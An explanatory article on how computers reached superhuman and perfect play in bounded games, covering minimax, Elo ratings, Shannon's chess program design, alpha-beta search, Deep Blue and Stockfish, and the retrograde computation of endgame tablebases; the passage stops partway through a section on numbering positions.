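# Superhuman machines in bounded games, from chess endgame tablebases to Go, and the idea of narrow versus general AI

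## Perfect play, ratings and what "superhuman" means in a game

Computer programs play chess, checkers, Go and several other board games better than any human. Programmers reached that level by three main methods: search through possible moves, tables of perfect play computed in advance, and neural networks that learn by playing against themselves. In the two best-known matches, IBM's Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

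These programs are narrow systems, each built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. A general system handles many different kinds of task, including some that nobody built it for, and generality comes in degrees. The two labels came into use long after the first chess programs, and people have argued ever since about what success in a game implies for general systems. Much of that argument depends on what a program has achieved when it wins.

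### Bounded games

A game is bounded when fixed rules define the legal moves, the number of possible positions is finite, and every finished game has a clear result. *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (Allis, 1994) describes chess, checkers, Go and bridge as micro worlds. A small set of rules determines every possible state, and a player needs neither common-sense knowledge nor natural language, both of which computers of the time lacked.

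In chess, checkers and Go, two players take turns, one player's gain is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), and both players can see everything relevant to the next move. Game theorists call this last property perfect information. Poker lacks it because players hold cards that the others cannot see. In backgammon nothing is hidden, but the available moves depend on dice rolls. The definitions of value and perfect play below apply to games without dice or hidden cards.

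A finite game can still have an enormous number of positions. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) gives approximate counts of 10^47 for chess and 10^170 for Go. Tic-tac-toe is small enough to count exactly. Each of its nine squares is empty or holds a cross or a circle, which makes 3^9 = 19,683 arrangements. Only 5,478 are legal, and 765 remain if rotations and mirror images count as the same position.

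Tic-tac-toe has more possible sequences of moves than positions. Filling the nine squares in any order allows up to 9! = 362,880 sequences. A position's game tree is the branching set of all move sequences that can follow from it, and the same position can appear on many branches.

### Minimax and the value of a position

A ply is one move by one player, so a move and its reply make two plies. Plaat works through a two-ply example in which the first player has three moves and the opponent has three replies to each. The scores are given from the first player's point of view, so the first player wants a high score and the opponent wants a low one.

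| First player's move | Scores after the three possible replies | Score after the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1, 2 | 1 |
| B | 3, 4, 2 | 2 |
| C | 1, 6, 5 | 1 |

Moves A and C both offer a chance of a 6, but a competent opponent will never allow it. The first player should choose B, which guarantees at least a 2. The calculation is max(min(6, 1, 2), min(3, 4, 2), min(1, 6, 5)) = max(1, 2, 1) = 2, and the procedure is called minimax because it alternates between taking minimums and maximums. It assumes that the opponent always finds the best reply. Against an opponent who replied at random, C would be better because its scores average 4, while those of A and B average 3.

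Suppose the tree continues until every branch reaches the end of the game, and a win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The number minimax then gives for the starting position is its game-theoretic value, the result when both sides play perfectly. A move is perfect if it does not worsen this value for the player who makes it. In tic-tac-toe the value is a draw.

Searching the whole tree is impractical in chess because the tree is too large. If every position has w possible moves, a tree of d plies has w^d end points, so the example has 3^2 = 9. A typical chess position has about 35 possible moves, so two plies lead to 1,225 end points and four plies to about 1.5 million. Plaat calculates that a computer evaluating one position per nanosecond would need 10^38 seconds to evaluate 10^47 positions, about 10^20 times the age of the universe. Chess programs therefore stop the search early and estimate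 the value of the positions they have reached.

### Zermelo's theorem

In 1912 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo gave an address on chess to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Cambridge, and published it the following year. According to the theorem that now carries his name, one of three things must be true of chess, whether or not anyone knows which: White has a strategy that wins against any defence, Black has one, or each player has a strategy that never loses.

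For a game that must end after a limited number of moves, the usual proof today works backwards from finished games, whose results are known. Minimax gives a value to each position from which every move leads to a known result, then to the positions before it, and so on to the start. In *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, Schwalbe and Walker (1997) trace the first backward proof to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Many textbooks attribute the argument to Zermelo, but Schwalbe and Walker translated his original paper and found no such reasoning in it.

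Zermelo was more interested in how long a win takes. He argued that a player in a winning position never needs more moves than there are positions in the game. A longer win would repeat some position, and the player could have skipped the moves in between by playing the first time as he did the second. In 1927 Dénes König pointed out a gap in this argument, since the opponent need not reply the same way both times. Zermelo sent König a corrected proof, and soon afterwards László Kalmár proved the three-way result for a much wider class of games, including some with infinitely many positions. Larson (2008), in *Introduction to Zermerlo's 1913 and 1927b*, finds the 1913 argument for the three-way result incomplete as well, but still considers that result the 1913 paper's most significant contribution.

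None of this helps anyone choose a move, and Zermelo wrote at the outset that his considerations did not deal with "any method of practical play". He left open whether the starting position is a win for either side, and nobody has yet proved an exact answer. He thought chess would lose "the character of a game" if someone did.

### Degrees of solution

A game is solved when someone has proved its result under perfect play. Allis distinguished three degrees of solution, taking two of the names from Paul Colley and the third from Donald Michie, and later researchers have kept the terms.

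A game is ultra-weakly solved when the value of the starting position is known. The standard example is Hex, in which two players place stones on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect a pair of opposite sides. Heule and Rothkrantz's *Solving games* credits John Nash with a 1949 proof that the first player wins on a board of any size. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could then place a stone anywhere and follow that same strategy, because an extra stone never does harm in Hex. Both players would win, which is impossible. Since Hex has no draws, the first player must have a winning strategy. The proof doesn't show what that strategy is, and when the paper was written, explicit winning strategies were known only for boards up to nine by nine.

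A game is weakly solved when a strategy is known for each side that secures at least the game-theoretic value from the starting position. It is strongly solved when such a strategy is known for every legal position, including those that arise only after blunders. Allis required in both definitions that the strategy run on reasonable resources, roughly a state-of-the-art computer and several minutes per move. Without this requirement, chess would already count as weakly solved, because searching the complete game tree would qualify as a strategy even though no machine could finish the search.

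A weak solution can be less useful in play than a strong one. Tic-tac-toe is a draw with perfect play, so a weak solution only guarantees a draw, even when the opponent blunders and offers a win. In a game that the first player wins, a weak solution may give the second player no useful guidance. Allis nevertheless counted a game as solved once it was weakly solved, and a survey talk, *Solution Methods for Two Player Games* (2023), uses the same default. By that standard checkers has been solved since 2007. Chess is not solved even ultra-weakly, although many of its endgames are strongly solved.

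Even in a strongly solved game, a position often has several perfect moves. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a program for this old board game that chooses perfect moves that give a fallible opponent more chances to make a mistake. This gives it a better chance of beating the game-theoretic value than a program that picks a perfect move at random.

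### Elo ratings

For unsolved games the usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, the expected score of A is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give 0.5. If A is 800 points ahead, the exponent is −800/400 = −2, and E = 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Over a hundred games A should collect about 99 points. That could mean 99 wins and a loss, or 98 wins and two draws; the formula does not separate the two.

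The formula uses only the difference between ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every player in a group would change no prediction, so a rating has meaning only relative to others in the same pool, the group whose members play one another. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives figures from the Computer Chess Rating Lists, which rate engines (chess-playing programs) on their games against one another. On 19 April 2026, Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela Chess Zero 3444. With a gap of 208 points, Stockfish would be expected to score about 77 per cent against Leela under that list's conditions. The gap of about 850 points between Stockfish's 3652 and a leading grandmaster's 2800 is not a valid measure of Stockfish's advantage, because the 2800 comes from games between humans under FIDE, the international chess federation, and too few games connect the two pools to fix one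 scale against the other.

A program can earn very different ratings in two pools of players on the same website. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network trained to imitate Stockfish's assessments of moves without searching ahead. In fast games on the chess site Lichess, the network earned a rating of 2895 against humans and 2299 against other programs. If the two ratings were comparable, the difference of 596 points would mean that the network should score 97 per cent against itself. Stockfish, at the setting used to produce the training data, was rated 2713 against programs. Comparing that figure with the network's rating against humans would place the network above Stockfish, but in the researchers' own tournament Stockfish finished some 400 points ahead.

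Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Humans tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and sometimes avoid losing because the network can be slow to finish a won game. Few humans on Lichess play against programs, so the two sets of ratings are poorly aligned. Programs may also exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than humans do. The researchers did not test which explanation matters most, and they limit their claim of grandmaster-level play to games against humans.

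More games between engines and people would not easily fix the rating scale. A player rated 800 points lower is expected to score one point in a hundred games, and a player rated 1,200 points lower one point in a thousand, so a match of ordinary length is too short to distinguish the two gaps. For this reason, Stockfish's developers say it is almost impossible to rate their engine on a human scale. They also say that accurately measuring differences between top engines typically takes tens of thousands of games. An Elo gap in one game is also not equivalent to the same gap in another. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) notes in a footnote that frequent draws in high-level chess compress the scale compared with Go or shogi (Japanese chess), because draws pull the scores of unequal players towards one half.

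### Four claims about superior play

Heule and Rothkrantz treat outplaying human masters and finding the value of a game as separate goals that can require quite different methods. People often fail to distinguish four claims when they talk about machines and games.

In its weakest sense, "superhuman" means that a program has beaten a champion in one match. A match has few games, so luck can decide it. If two players are equally strong and no game is drawn, a particular one of them will win at least four games out of five about 19 per cent of the time, so AlphaGo's 4–1 score would have been modest evidence on its own. Its 2017 win over Ke Jie, another champion, strengthened the case. Allis recalls that after Arthur Samuel's checkers program won a single game against a human master, many people concluded that a machine had reached master strength, and some believed that checkers had been solved.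 Programs began to compete with the best human checkers players only decades later.

A program is superhuman when it is reliably better than the best humans at a stated task under stated conditions. Showing this takes many games or a very large margin, and a superhuman program can still lose occasionally. The conditions can affect a program's rating. Ruoss and colleagues ran Stockfish in two ways that used about the same total time per position. Its rating was 2713 when it spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move, and 2940 when it could divide 1.5 seconds freely among the moves.

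Perfect play is defined by the game-theoretic value of positions, so no record of victories over people can establish it. A program may win every game while repeatedly making moves that a perfect opponent would punish. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues was strong but far from perfect. It gave the same top score to every overwhelmingly favourable move, switched between different ways of winning, and sometimes drew or even lost games that it had all but won. The researchers had to add a check by Stockfish to make it finish. Perfect play also does not guarantee the best results against people. In a game that is a draw with perfect play, a perfect player who sets no problems may draw with opponents whom a slightly imperfect player would beat by setting harder ones.

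Being unbeatable is different again. In checkers, where perfect play leads to a draw, a program that holds the weak solution cannot lose from the starting position. In Hex, the second player loses, however well they play, if the first player makes no mistakes. A player could also be unbeatable but imperfect, if it let some won positions become draws but never losses. For programs that are only superhuman, a rating summarises results against the opponents they have met. It gives little assurance about an opponent who studies one program to find positions it misjudges. Ruoss and colleagues accept that their network could be open to this because it nearly always plays the same move in the same position, so someone who played it often enough might find a weakness and use it again.

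## How chess engines search and evaluate positions

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) introduced the basic design for a chess program that stops its search early and estimates how good the resulting positions are. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wrote the paper before any computer had played a full game. Alan Turing had designed a chess program in 1947, according to the Computer History Museum's *Early Theorists*, but he had to test it himself with pencil and paper.

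Shannon first considered perfect play. One way to achieve it would be a "dictionary" giving the correct move in every position, but he estimated that there were roughly 10^43 positions. He aimed instead for the level of a good human player. Programmers later made the dictionary idea work for endgames with few pieces.

### Shannon's evaluation function and his two strategies

An evaluation function is a rule that estimates how good a position is without playing it out. Shannon built his from the maxims in chess books. If each quantity stands for White's count minus Black's, his example was

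f = 200(kings) + 9(queens) + 5(rooks) + 3(bishops + knights) + (pawns) − 0.5(weak pawns) + 0.1(legal moves),

where weak pawns are doubled, backward or isolated ones. Suppose White has an extra knight, Black has two extra pawns, and White has one more weak pawn and five more legal moves. Then f = 3 − 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which puts White about a pawn ahead. The king's 200 is larger than all the other terms together, so checkmate outweighs any gain of material. Shannon called the 0.5 and the 0.1 rough estimates. His appendix lists further terms, such as rooks on open files and pinned pieces, and he thought that experiments should settle their values.

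Shannon's Type A strategy examines every sequence of moves to a fixed depth, evaluates the final positions and works back by minimax. With about 30 legal moves in each position, three moves by each side lead to about 10^9 final positions. Even at one microsecond per evaluation, which Shannon thought very optimistic, the machine would need more than 16 minutes for each move. It would also play weakly, because it would look only three moves ahead.

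Human masters search more selectively. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked masters to think aloud while choosing a move, and in one case Shannon describes, the master considered 16 variations and 44 positions in all. Shannon's Type B strategy therefore explores only the moves that a second function rates as promising, giving priority to checks, captures and attacks, and follows forcing lines further than quiet ones. The risk is that the program rejects a winning move without exploring it. For example, moving a piece to a square where the opponent can take it usually looks absurd but occasionally wins the game.

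Shannon expected Type B programs to be stronger, and most early programmers agreed. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, Type B remained more popular until the 1970s, when faster computers and more efficient search made Type A programs stronger. Much of that efficiency came from a method not in Shannon's paper.

### Alpha-beta search

Alpha-beta search chooses the same move as minimax but skips branches that cannot change the choice. John McCarthy came up with the idea around the time of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on artificial intelligence. He recommended it to Alex Bernstein, who was writing a chess program at IBM, but Bernstein was unconvinced.

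The two-ply tree used earlier to explain minimax shows how it works:

| First player's move | Scores, in the order searched |
|---|---|
| A | 6, 1, 2 |
| B | 3, 4, 2 |
| C | 1, 6, 5 |

The program looks at all three replies to A and gives A a value of 1. It does the same for B and gets 2. The first reply to C scores 1. The opponent will pick that reply or one that scores lower, so C cannot be worth more than 1, which is less than the 2 the first player can get from B. The program can therefore skip C's other two replies and check seven end points instead of nine.

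A better order saves more. If the program starts with B, then tries the reply scoring 1 first under both A and C, it can reject each of those moves after checking one end point, for a total of 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 end points. With the worst order, it saves nothing.

In deeper trees, the program carries two numbers down each branch. Alpha is the score the first player can already guarantee elsewhere, and beta is the score the opponent can already hold that player to. When a position's value falls outside the range between them, the program stops searching the position. In the small example, alpha was 2 when the search reached C.

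If the best move always comes first, a tree with b moves in every position and a depth of d plies requires

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

end points, where the brackets mean rounding d/2 up and down. To prove that the first player can get at least a certain score, the program needs only one good move for that player at each turn, but it must check every reply. To prove that the first player can get no more, it needs one good reply to every move. With b = 35 and d = 8, each proof takes 35^4 = 1,500,625 end points. The line in which both sides always play their best move belongs to both proofs, so the total is 3,001,249. Plain minimax would need 35^8, or about 2.25 trillion.

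In the best case, alpha-beta lets a program search about twice as deep for the same effort. Shannon's search of three moves by each side has 30^6 = 729 million end points, which he rounded up to a billion. Alpha-beta could reduce that to 53,999, which would take about a twentieth of a second at his speed of one per microsecond.

No program reaches the best case in practice, because it would have to identify the best move in every position before searching. Programs get closer to it by iterative deepening. They search one ply deep, then two, then three, each time starting with the best move from the previous round. The shallow rounds add little work because each extra ply multiplies the size of the tree.

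*A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) lists iterative deepening and transposition tables among the main enhancements to alpha-beta. A transposition table stores the score, search depth and best move found for positions already searched, since different move orders can lead to the same position. For example, White can bring out the two knights in either order, and if Black plays the same moves, the resulting position is identical. When a position comes up again, the program can reuse the score if the earlier search went deep enough. Otherwise, the stored move is still a good one to try first.

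### The horizon effect and quiescence search

Stopping at a fixed depth causes errors at the last ply. If the last move in a line is White's queen taking Black's queen, Shannon's formula puts White nine points ahead, although Black will recapture on the next move. Shannon warned that his formula made sense only in quiet positions. He proposed continuing each line until no piece was under serious attack and no dangerous check was available, for at least two moves and at most perhaps ten.

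Modern engines handle this with quiescence search. At the depth limit, they keep searching, but only through captures and sometimes other forcing moves. The player to move may also decline to capture and accept the current evaluation. For example, if material is level and White's rook can take a defended pawn, the capture puts White one point ahead, but the recapture leaves White four points behind. White does better to decline, so the position scores 0.

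A search can also miss a loss that one side is able to delay. Suppose Black's bishop is trapped and White will win it in a few moves. Black can offer pawns that White has to deal with first. If this pushes the capture of the bishop past the last ply, the search counts only the loss of a pawn, so the program gives up the pawn and still loses the bishop a few moves later. Programmers call this the horizon effect. Deeper search makes it rarer but does not remove it, because a loss can still fall beyond any depth limit. Many programs therefore also search certain lines further, for example after a check.

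### Deep Blue

Deep Blue combined all these methods with hardware built for chess. The project began in 1985 at Carnegie Mellon University, where Feng-hsiung Hsu designed a chip that generated legal moves. In 1988 its second machine, Deep Thought, which searched about 700,000 positions per second, became the first computer to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Hsu and his colleague Murray Campbell then moved to IBM, and Joseph Hoane joined them in late 1990.

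The 1997 version of Deep Blue was an IBM supercomputer with 30 nodes and 480 chess chips, 16 to a node. Each chip had a move generator, an evaluation function and the circuits for an alpha-beta search. One node searched the first few plies of the tree and sent the resulting positions to the other nodes. Those nodes searched a few more plies and passed the resulting positions to the chips, which searched the last four or five plies and then ran a quiescence search.

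*IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) gives the speed of one chip as 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. The usually quoted speed for the whole machine is 200 million, which the design team presented as an average in slides for Hot Chips, a processor design conference. In the longer searches of the 1997 match, the machine averaged 126 million. Deep Blue searched close to 200 million positions per second in quiet positions and about 100 million in tactical ones.

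In three minutes, Deep Blue could search every line to a depth of about 12 plies. The team wanted this guaranteed minimum to guard against simple oversights. The program searched some lines much further. Each side accumulated credit whenever it had only one good move, or very few, in a position. When the credit was large enough, the program used it to search deeper. It therefore searched deepest in forcing sequences, where one side repeatedly has only one adequate reply.

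The evaluation function had about 8,000 features, and the team set most of their weights by hand. According to the Hot Chips slides, raw chip speed was secondary to fitting everything onto one chip. The designers tried to include every evaluation term from chess books and added terms to deal with known weaknesses of computers. They also split the evaluation into a fast part and a slow part, so that a chip could skip the slow part when the fast part's score was already far outside the range between alpha and beta.

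Deep Blue had an opening book of about 4,000 positions, prepared by the grandmaster Joel Benjamin and other strong players. When a game left the book, it could use statistics from 700,000 games to give a bonus to moves that strong players had often chosen with success. It also had endgame tables for all positions with five or fewer pieces and some with six, but these played no critical part against Kasparov.

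### The matches against Kasparov

Kasparov played two six-game matches against Deep Blue, in Philadelphia in February 1996 and in New York in May 1997. The first was against an earlier version with 216 chips.

| Match | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Game 5 | Game 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Deep Blue | Kasparov | draw | draw | Kasparov | Kasparov | Kasparov 4–2 |
| 1997 | Kasparov | Deep Blue | draw | draw | draw | Deep Blue | Deep Blue 3½–2½ |

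A computer first beat a reigning world champion under normal tournament conditions in the opening game of a 1996 match, and first won a whole match under those conditions in 1997.

Most of the controversy concerns the second game of the 1997 match. Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and made a quiet move that kept Kasparov's pieces shut in. He did not believe a computer would play this way, and he later resigned the game. Analysts soon found a line that appeared to save a draw.

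Kasparov suggested that a human had intervened and asked for the machine's logs. IBM denied cheating and said that people had changed the program only between games, which the rules allowed. It refused to hand over the logs at the time but later published them online. Kasparov also complained that he could not study Deep Blue's games beforehand, while the IBM team could study his. He asked for another match, but IBM declined and retired the machine. Years later, after going over the games with modern engines, he said that he respected the Deep Blue team more than he had before but thought less of how both sides had played.

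The last game, which decided the match, took only 19 moves. Kasparov chose a defence in which White can sacrifice a knight for a strong attack, and Deep Blue made the sacrifice. The move was in its opening book, so the program did not have to find it by search, and human preparation contributed to the result.

If two equal players draw half their games, each has a 39 per cent chance of winning a six-game match. Deep Blue's score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a lead of about 58 Elo points, but the rough 95 per cent range is from about 140 points weaker than Kasparov to about 310 points stronger. If Kasparov had found the draw in the second game and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3. He also chose unusual openings to take the machine out of its opening book, so the games were not a neutral sample of his chess.

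The match showed that a computer could beat the world champion over several games at tournament speed. It could not show that Deep Blue was reliably better than the best humans, and IBM retired the machine, so nobody could collect more games. Three matches in 2002 and 2003 between leading players and programs on commercially available computers were all drawn. The evidence became much stronger in 2005 and 2006. In 2006, Deep Fritz, running on a desktop computer, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 in the last major match of this kind.

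### Stockfish and testing by large numbers of games

Stockfish, first released in November 2008, is free and open-source, so anyone can propose a change to it. Contributors test proposals on Fishtest, which runs games between the old and new versions on volunteers' computers. The developers keep a change only if the results support it. Fishtest plays enough games to detect a gain of two or three Elo points, and many such gains add up.

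Stockfish's developers often report results in game pairs, in which two versions of the engine play the same opening twice with colours reversed. An opening that favours White therefore helps both versions equally. The version with the higher total score wins the pair.

For its first twelve years, Stockfish used a handmade evaluation function, much more elaborate than Shannon's but of the same general kind. In August 2020 the developers added a neural network called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network", which shogi programmers had introduced. They trained it on millions of positions scored by searches of moderate depth, so it could estimate in one step what the engine would otherwise have needed a search to find out.

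A neural network takes much longer to run than a simple formula, which matters because a chess engine evaluates millions of positions per second. NNUE saves time by reusing most of the calculation from one position to the next. In the original design, each input stood for a combination of one side's king square, a piece other than a king, and that piece's square. This gives 64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960 possible inputs for each side, but at most 30 are active at once, one for each piece other than the two kings. Each input has a set of 256 weights, and the first layer adds together the sets for the active inputs. An ordinary move switches one input off and another on, so the engine subtracts one set and adds another instead of adding as many as 30 sets again. When a king moves, all of that side's inputs change, and the engine recalculates that side's sum. The remaining layers are small enough to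 run quickly on an ordinary processor.

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two tests of the network against the handmade evaluation:

| Time for each side | Games | Wins | Losses | Draws | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds plus 0.1 per move, one processor thread | 60,000 | 24,193 | 8,543 | 27,264 | 92.8 ± 2.1 |
| 20 seconds plus 0.2 per move, eight threads | 40,000 | 12,756 | 2,677 | 24,567 | 89.5 ± 2.0 |

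The error margins here are about two points either way, while the range for Deep Blue's six games is about 450 points wide. However, these tests measure one version of Stockfish against another in very fast games, so a 90-point gain may not be the same size against other opponents.

The network made the engine slower but stronger. Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version searched more than 50 million positions per second, half as many as the old one. Stockfish 12 brought the network to ordinary users later in 2020, and its developers expected it to win at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against version 11. Stockfish 12 kept alpha-beta search and needed no graphics card. The developers removed the handmade evaluation from the code in August 2023, when it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to project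 documentation reposted in *SF wiki exploration*. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it.

The current version, Stockfish 19, came out on 5 September 2026. Its developers measured a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18, released in January. They trained the new network on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned chess through self-play. In November 2026 Stockfish was rated about 3650 on the main list of the Computer Chess Rating Lists, which uses a time control of 40 moves in 15 minutes.

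Stockfish's lead over other engines can be small. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives ratings for two variants that shuffle the starting position. In Fischer random chess, the engine Reckless was rated 4101 and Stockfish 18 was rated 4093, with error margins of 8 and 9 points, so the gap is too small to show which is stronger. In Chess324, which leaves the kings and rooks on their usual squares, Stockfish 18 led Reckless by 3829 to 3822. Stockfish 19 had not yet entered either list. The two lists are separate pools, so their ratings cannot be compared.

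### Why ordinary computers now play better than Deep Blue

Faster hardware is part of the explanation. At the time of the 1997 match, a leading program for home computers evaluated only 15,000 to 20,000 moves per second, according to *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*. Two years later, Hsu calculated that a redesigned chip could reach about 30 million positions per second and might let a desktop computer or even a laptop beat the world champion. On today's fastest machines, Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions per second, about four times Deep Blue's average in the match.

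Engines without special chips overtook the best humans well before ordinary computers matched Deep Blue's speed. Deep Fritz examined about 8 million positions per second in its 2006 match against Kramnik, roughly a sixteenth of Deep Blue's average. It still reached an average depth of 17 or 18 plies in the middlegame, compared with Deep Blue's 12. The depths are not strictly comparable, because Deep Blue searched every line to 12 plies, while Deep Fritz skipped or shortened many lines.

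Chess engines now use a safer form of the selective search in Shannon's Type B strategy. An engine first searches the most promising moves in a position to full depth, then searches the rest less deeply. If one of the rest scores better than expected, the engine searches it again at full depth. It can therefore reconsider a strange-looking sacrifice that a strict Type B program would have discarded. In null-move pruning, another common method, the engine lets one side skip its turn and runs a shallow search. If that side's position is still too good for the opponent to allow, the engine drops the branch. The method fails in positions where having to move is a disadvantage. These occur mostly in endgames, so engines restrict its use there.

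Search and evaluation have kept improving since then. Stockfish's developers say version 17 analyses games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality. The speedup comes from the software, since the comparison describes what a user gains by upgrading.

Deep Blue never played a modern engine, so we can compare them only through its recorded games and through engines' results against people. While preparing for a match against Deep Fritz planned for 2001, Kramnik went through the 1997 games with Fritz running on a laptop, and was shocked to find Fritz playing better than Deep Blue. In January 2020 the developers of Stockfish 11 estimated that on a four-core processor it could match the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time, which is less than a fifth of a second for every three minutes. The exact ratio is uncertain, but version 11 still used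 the handmade evaluation, and every later release has been stronger.

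## How endgame tablebases are computed

An endgame tablebase is a stored table of the game-theoretic value of every position with a given set of pieces, usually along with the distance to the win. Shannon imagined a similar dictionary for all of chess. A program that has a table for the position on the board doesn't need an evaluation function. It looks up the position after each legal move and plays the move with the best value. Each table is therefore a strong solution of its endgame. By convention the kings count as pieces, so king and rook against king is a three-piece endgame.

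### Working backwards from checkmate

Programmers compute the tables by retrograde analysis, working backwards from finished games to find the value of every earlier position in a set. The program lists every legal arrangement of the pieces twice, once with White to move and once with Black to move. It then follows these steps:

1. Mark every checkmate as lost for the player to move.
2. Take each newly marked loss and undo the opponent's last move in every possible way. Each position this produces is won for the player to move there, because one move reaches a loss for the opponent.
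3. Take each newly marked win and undo the last move in the same way. Mark a position this produces as lost only if every legal move from it reaches a win for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new marks appear. Every unfinished position that still has no mark is a draw.

King and rook against king gives a short example. Columns have letters and rows have numbers, so Rc8 means the rook moves to c8 and Ka8 means the king moves to a8. White's king stays on b6 throughout.

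| Rook | Black's king | To move | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c8 | a8 | Black | lost in 0 plies | checkmate |
| c1 | a8 | White | won in 1 ply | Rc8 is mate |
| c1 | b8 | Black | lost in 2 plies | Ka8 is the only legal move |
| c2 | b8 | White | won in 3 plies | Rc1 reaches the loss in the row above |

In the checkmate, the rook attacks the whole eighth row and White's king guards a7 and b7. The rook must have come from one of the squares c1 through c7, because if it had already been on the eighth row, Black's king would have been in check with White to move, which is illegal. Undoing the rook's move therefore gives seven positions that White wins in one ply, including the one with the rook on c1.

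The program then undoes Black's move to a8, which puts the king back on b8. White's king guards a7, b7 and c7, and the rook guards c8, so Ka8 is the only legal move and Black is lost. Undoing one more White move can put the rook on c2, where White wins by playing Rc1, which forces Ka8, and then Rc8 mate. Moving the rook to any square from c3 to c7 also works, because White only needs to pass the turn to Black.

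Step 3 would be slow if the program had to examine every legal move each time it returned to a position. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* explains the usual shortcut, a counter of untested moves. The program first stores the number of legal moves in each position, then subtracts one whenever it finds that a move from that position reaches a win for the opponent. When the counter falls to zero, every move loses, and the program replaces the counter with a loss. Positions that still hold a counter at the end are draws.

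Suppose the rook is on d1 and Black is to move with the king on b8. Black has two legal moves, Ka8 and Kc8, so the counter starts at 2. After Ka8, White mates at once with Rd8, so the counter drops to 1 when the program processes wins in one ply. After Kc8, White needs three plies: a waiting move such as Rd2, the forced reply Kb8, and Rd8 mate. When the program processes wins in three plies, the counter reaches 0 and the program records a loss for Black in four plies.

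If the rook is instead on c8, next to Black's king on b8, Black's only legal move is to capture it. That leaves two bare kings, which is a draw, so the counter stays at 1 and the original position is also a draw.

Processing positions in order of distance also makes the distances correct. The program marks a win as soon as one move works, so it records the quickest win, and marks a loss only when every defence has failed, so it records the longest resistance. A program using a table with only wins, draws and losses might never finish a won game. From c2, for example, White could move the rook up and down the c-file for ever without giving up the win. A program that always picks the move with the shortest distance gets closer to mate with each move.

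Considine (2024), in *Compressed Game Solving*, states the method in terms of sets. Let W_i contain the positions that the player to move can win within i plies, and L_i those that the player to move loses within i plies. Then

W_(i+1) = W_0 ∪ {positions with at least one move into L_i}

L_(i+1) = L_0 ∪ {unfinished positions whose moves all lead into W_i}.

In chess, L_0 is the set of checkmates, and W_0 is empty because the checkmated player is always the one to move. The word "unfinished" excludes stalemates, in which the player to move is not in check but has no legal move. Without it, stalemates would count as losses because they have no move that leads outside W_i.

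The sets can only grow, and the number of positions is finite, so the growth must stop. With White to move, king and rook against king has 175,168 legal positions, according to *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026). White can force mate from all of them in at most 16 moves, or 31 plies.

### Captures and promotions

A capture leads to an endgame with fewer pieces, so the program must compute the smaller tables first. A four-piece table depends on three-piece tables, a five-piece table on four-piece tables, and so on.

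Promotion turns a pawn into a queen, rook, bishop or knight without changing the number of pieces, so an endgame with pawns depends on tables with the same number of pieces but fewer pawns. Lichess' *Op1* sets out the order in which to compute the eight-piece tables. Endgames without pawns come first, because they depend only on the seven-piece tables. Endgames with one pawn come next, then those with two, and so on up to six.

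A correct tablebase must account for promotion to a rook, bishop or knight as well as a queen, because in a few positions only promotion to a lesser piece wins or saves the game. This adds a great deal of work. In Lichess's example of king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn, each pawn can remain a pawn or become one of four pieces. White's three pawns therefore allow 35 combinations and Black's pawn allows 5, so a correct table requires 35 × 5 = 175 eight-piece endgames, counting the original. If pawns promoted only to queens, the number would be 4 × 2 = 8.

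Chess tablebases normally leave out castling. By the time so few pieces remain, players have nearly always castled or lost the right to do so. According to Lichess, less than 0.2 per cent of all eight-piece positions have castling rights.

An error in a small table can spread to every larger table that depends on it. The generator *syzygy1/tb*, by the Dutch mathematician Ronald de Man, therefore comes with a separate program that checks finished tables for consistency. For example, a position won in three plies must have a move to a position lost in two, and no move to a position lost in fewer. The check can catch both hardware and compression faults.

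### Numbering and compressing positions

The program gives each position a number, which serves as the address of its value in the table, so the table does not store the positions. To look up a position, an engine calculates its number and reads the value at that address.

Three different pieces can be placed on 64 squares in 64^3 = 262,144 ways if they may share a square. Symmetry makes most of these placements redundant in an endgame without pawns, because rotating or reflecting the board does not change the result. Stiller (1996), in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, uses this symmetry to restrict one king to a triangle of ten squares.

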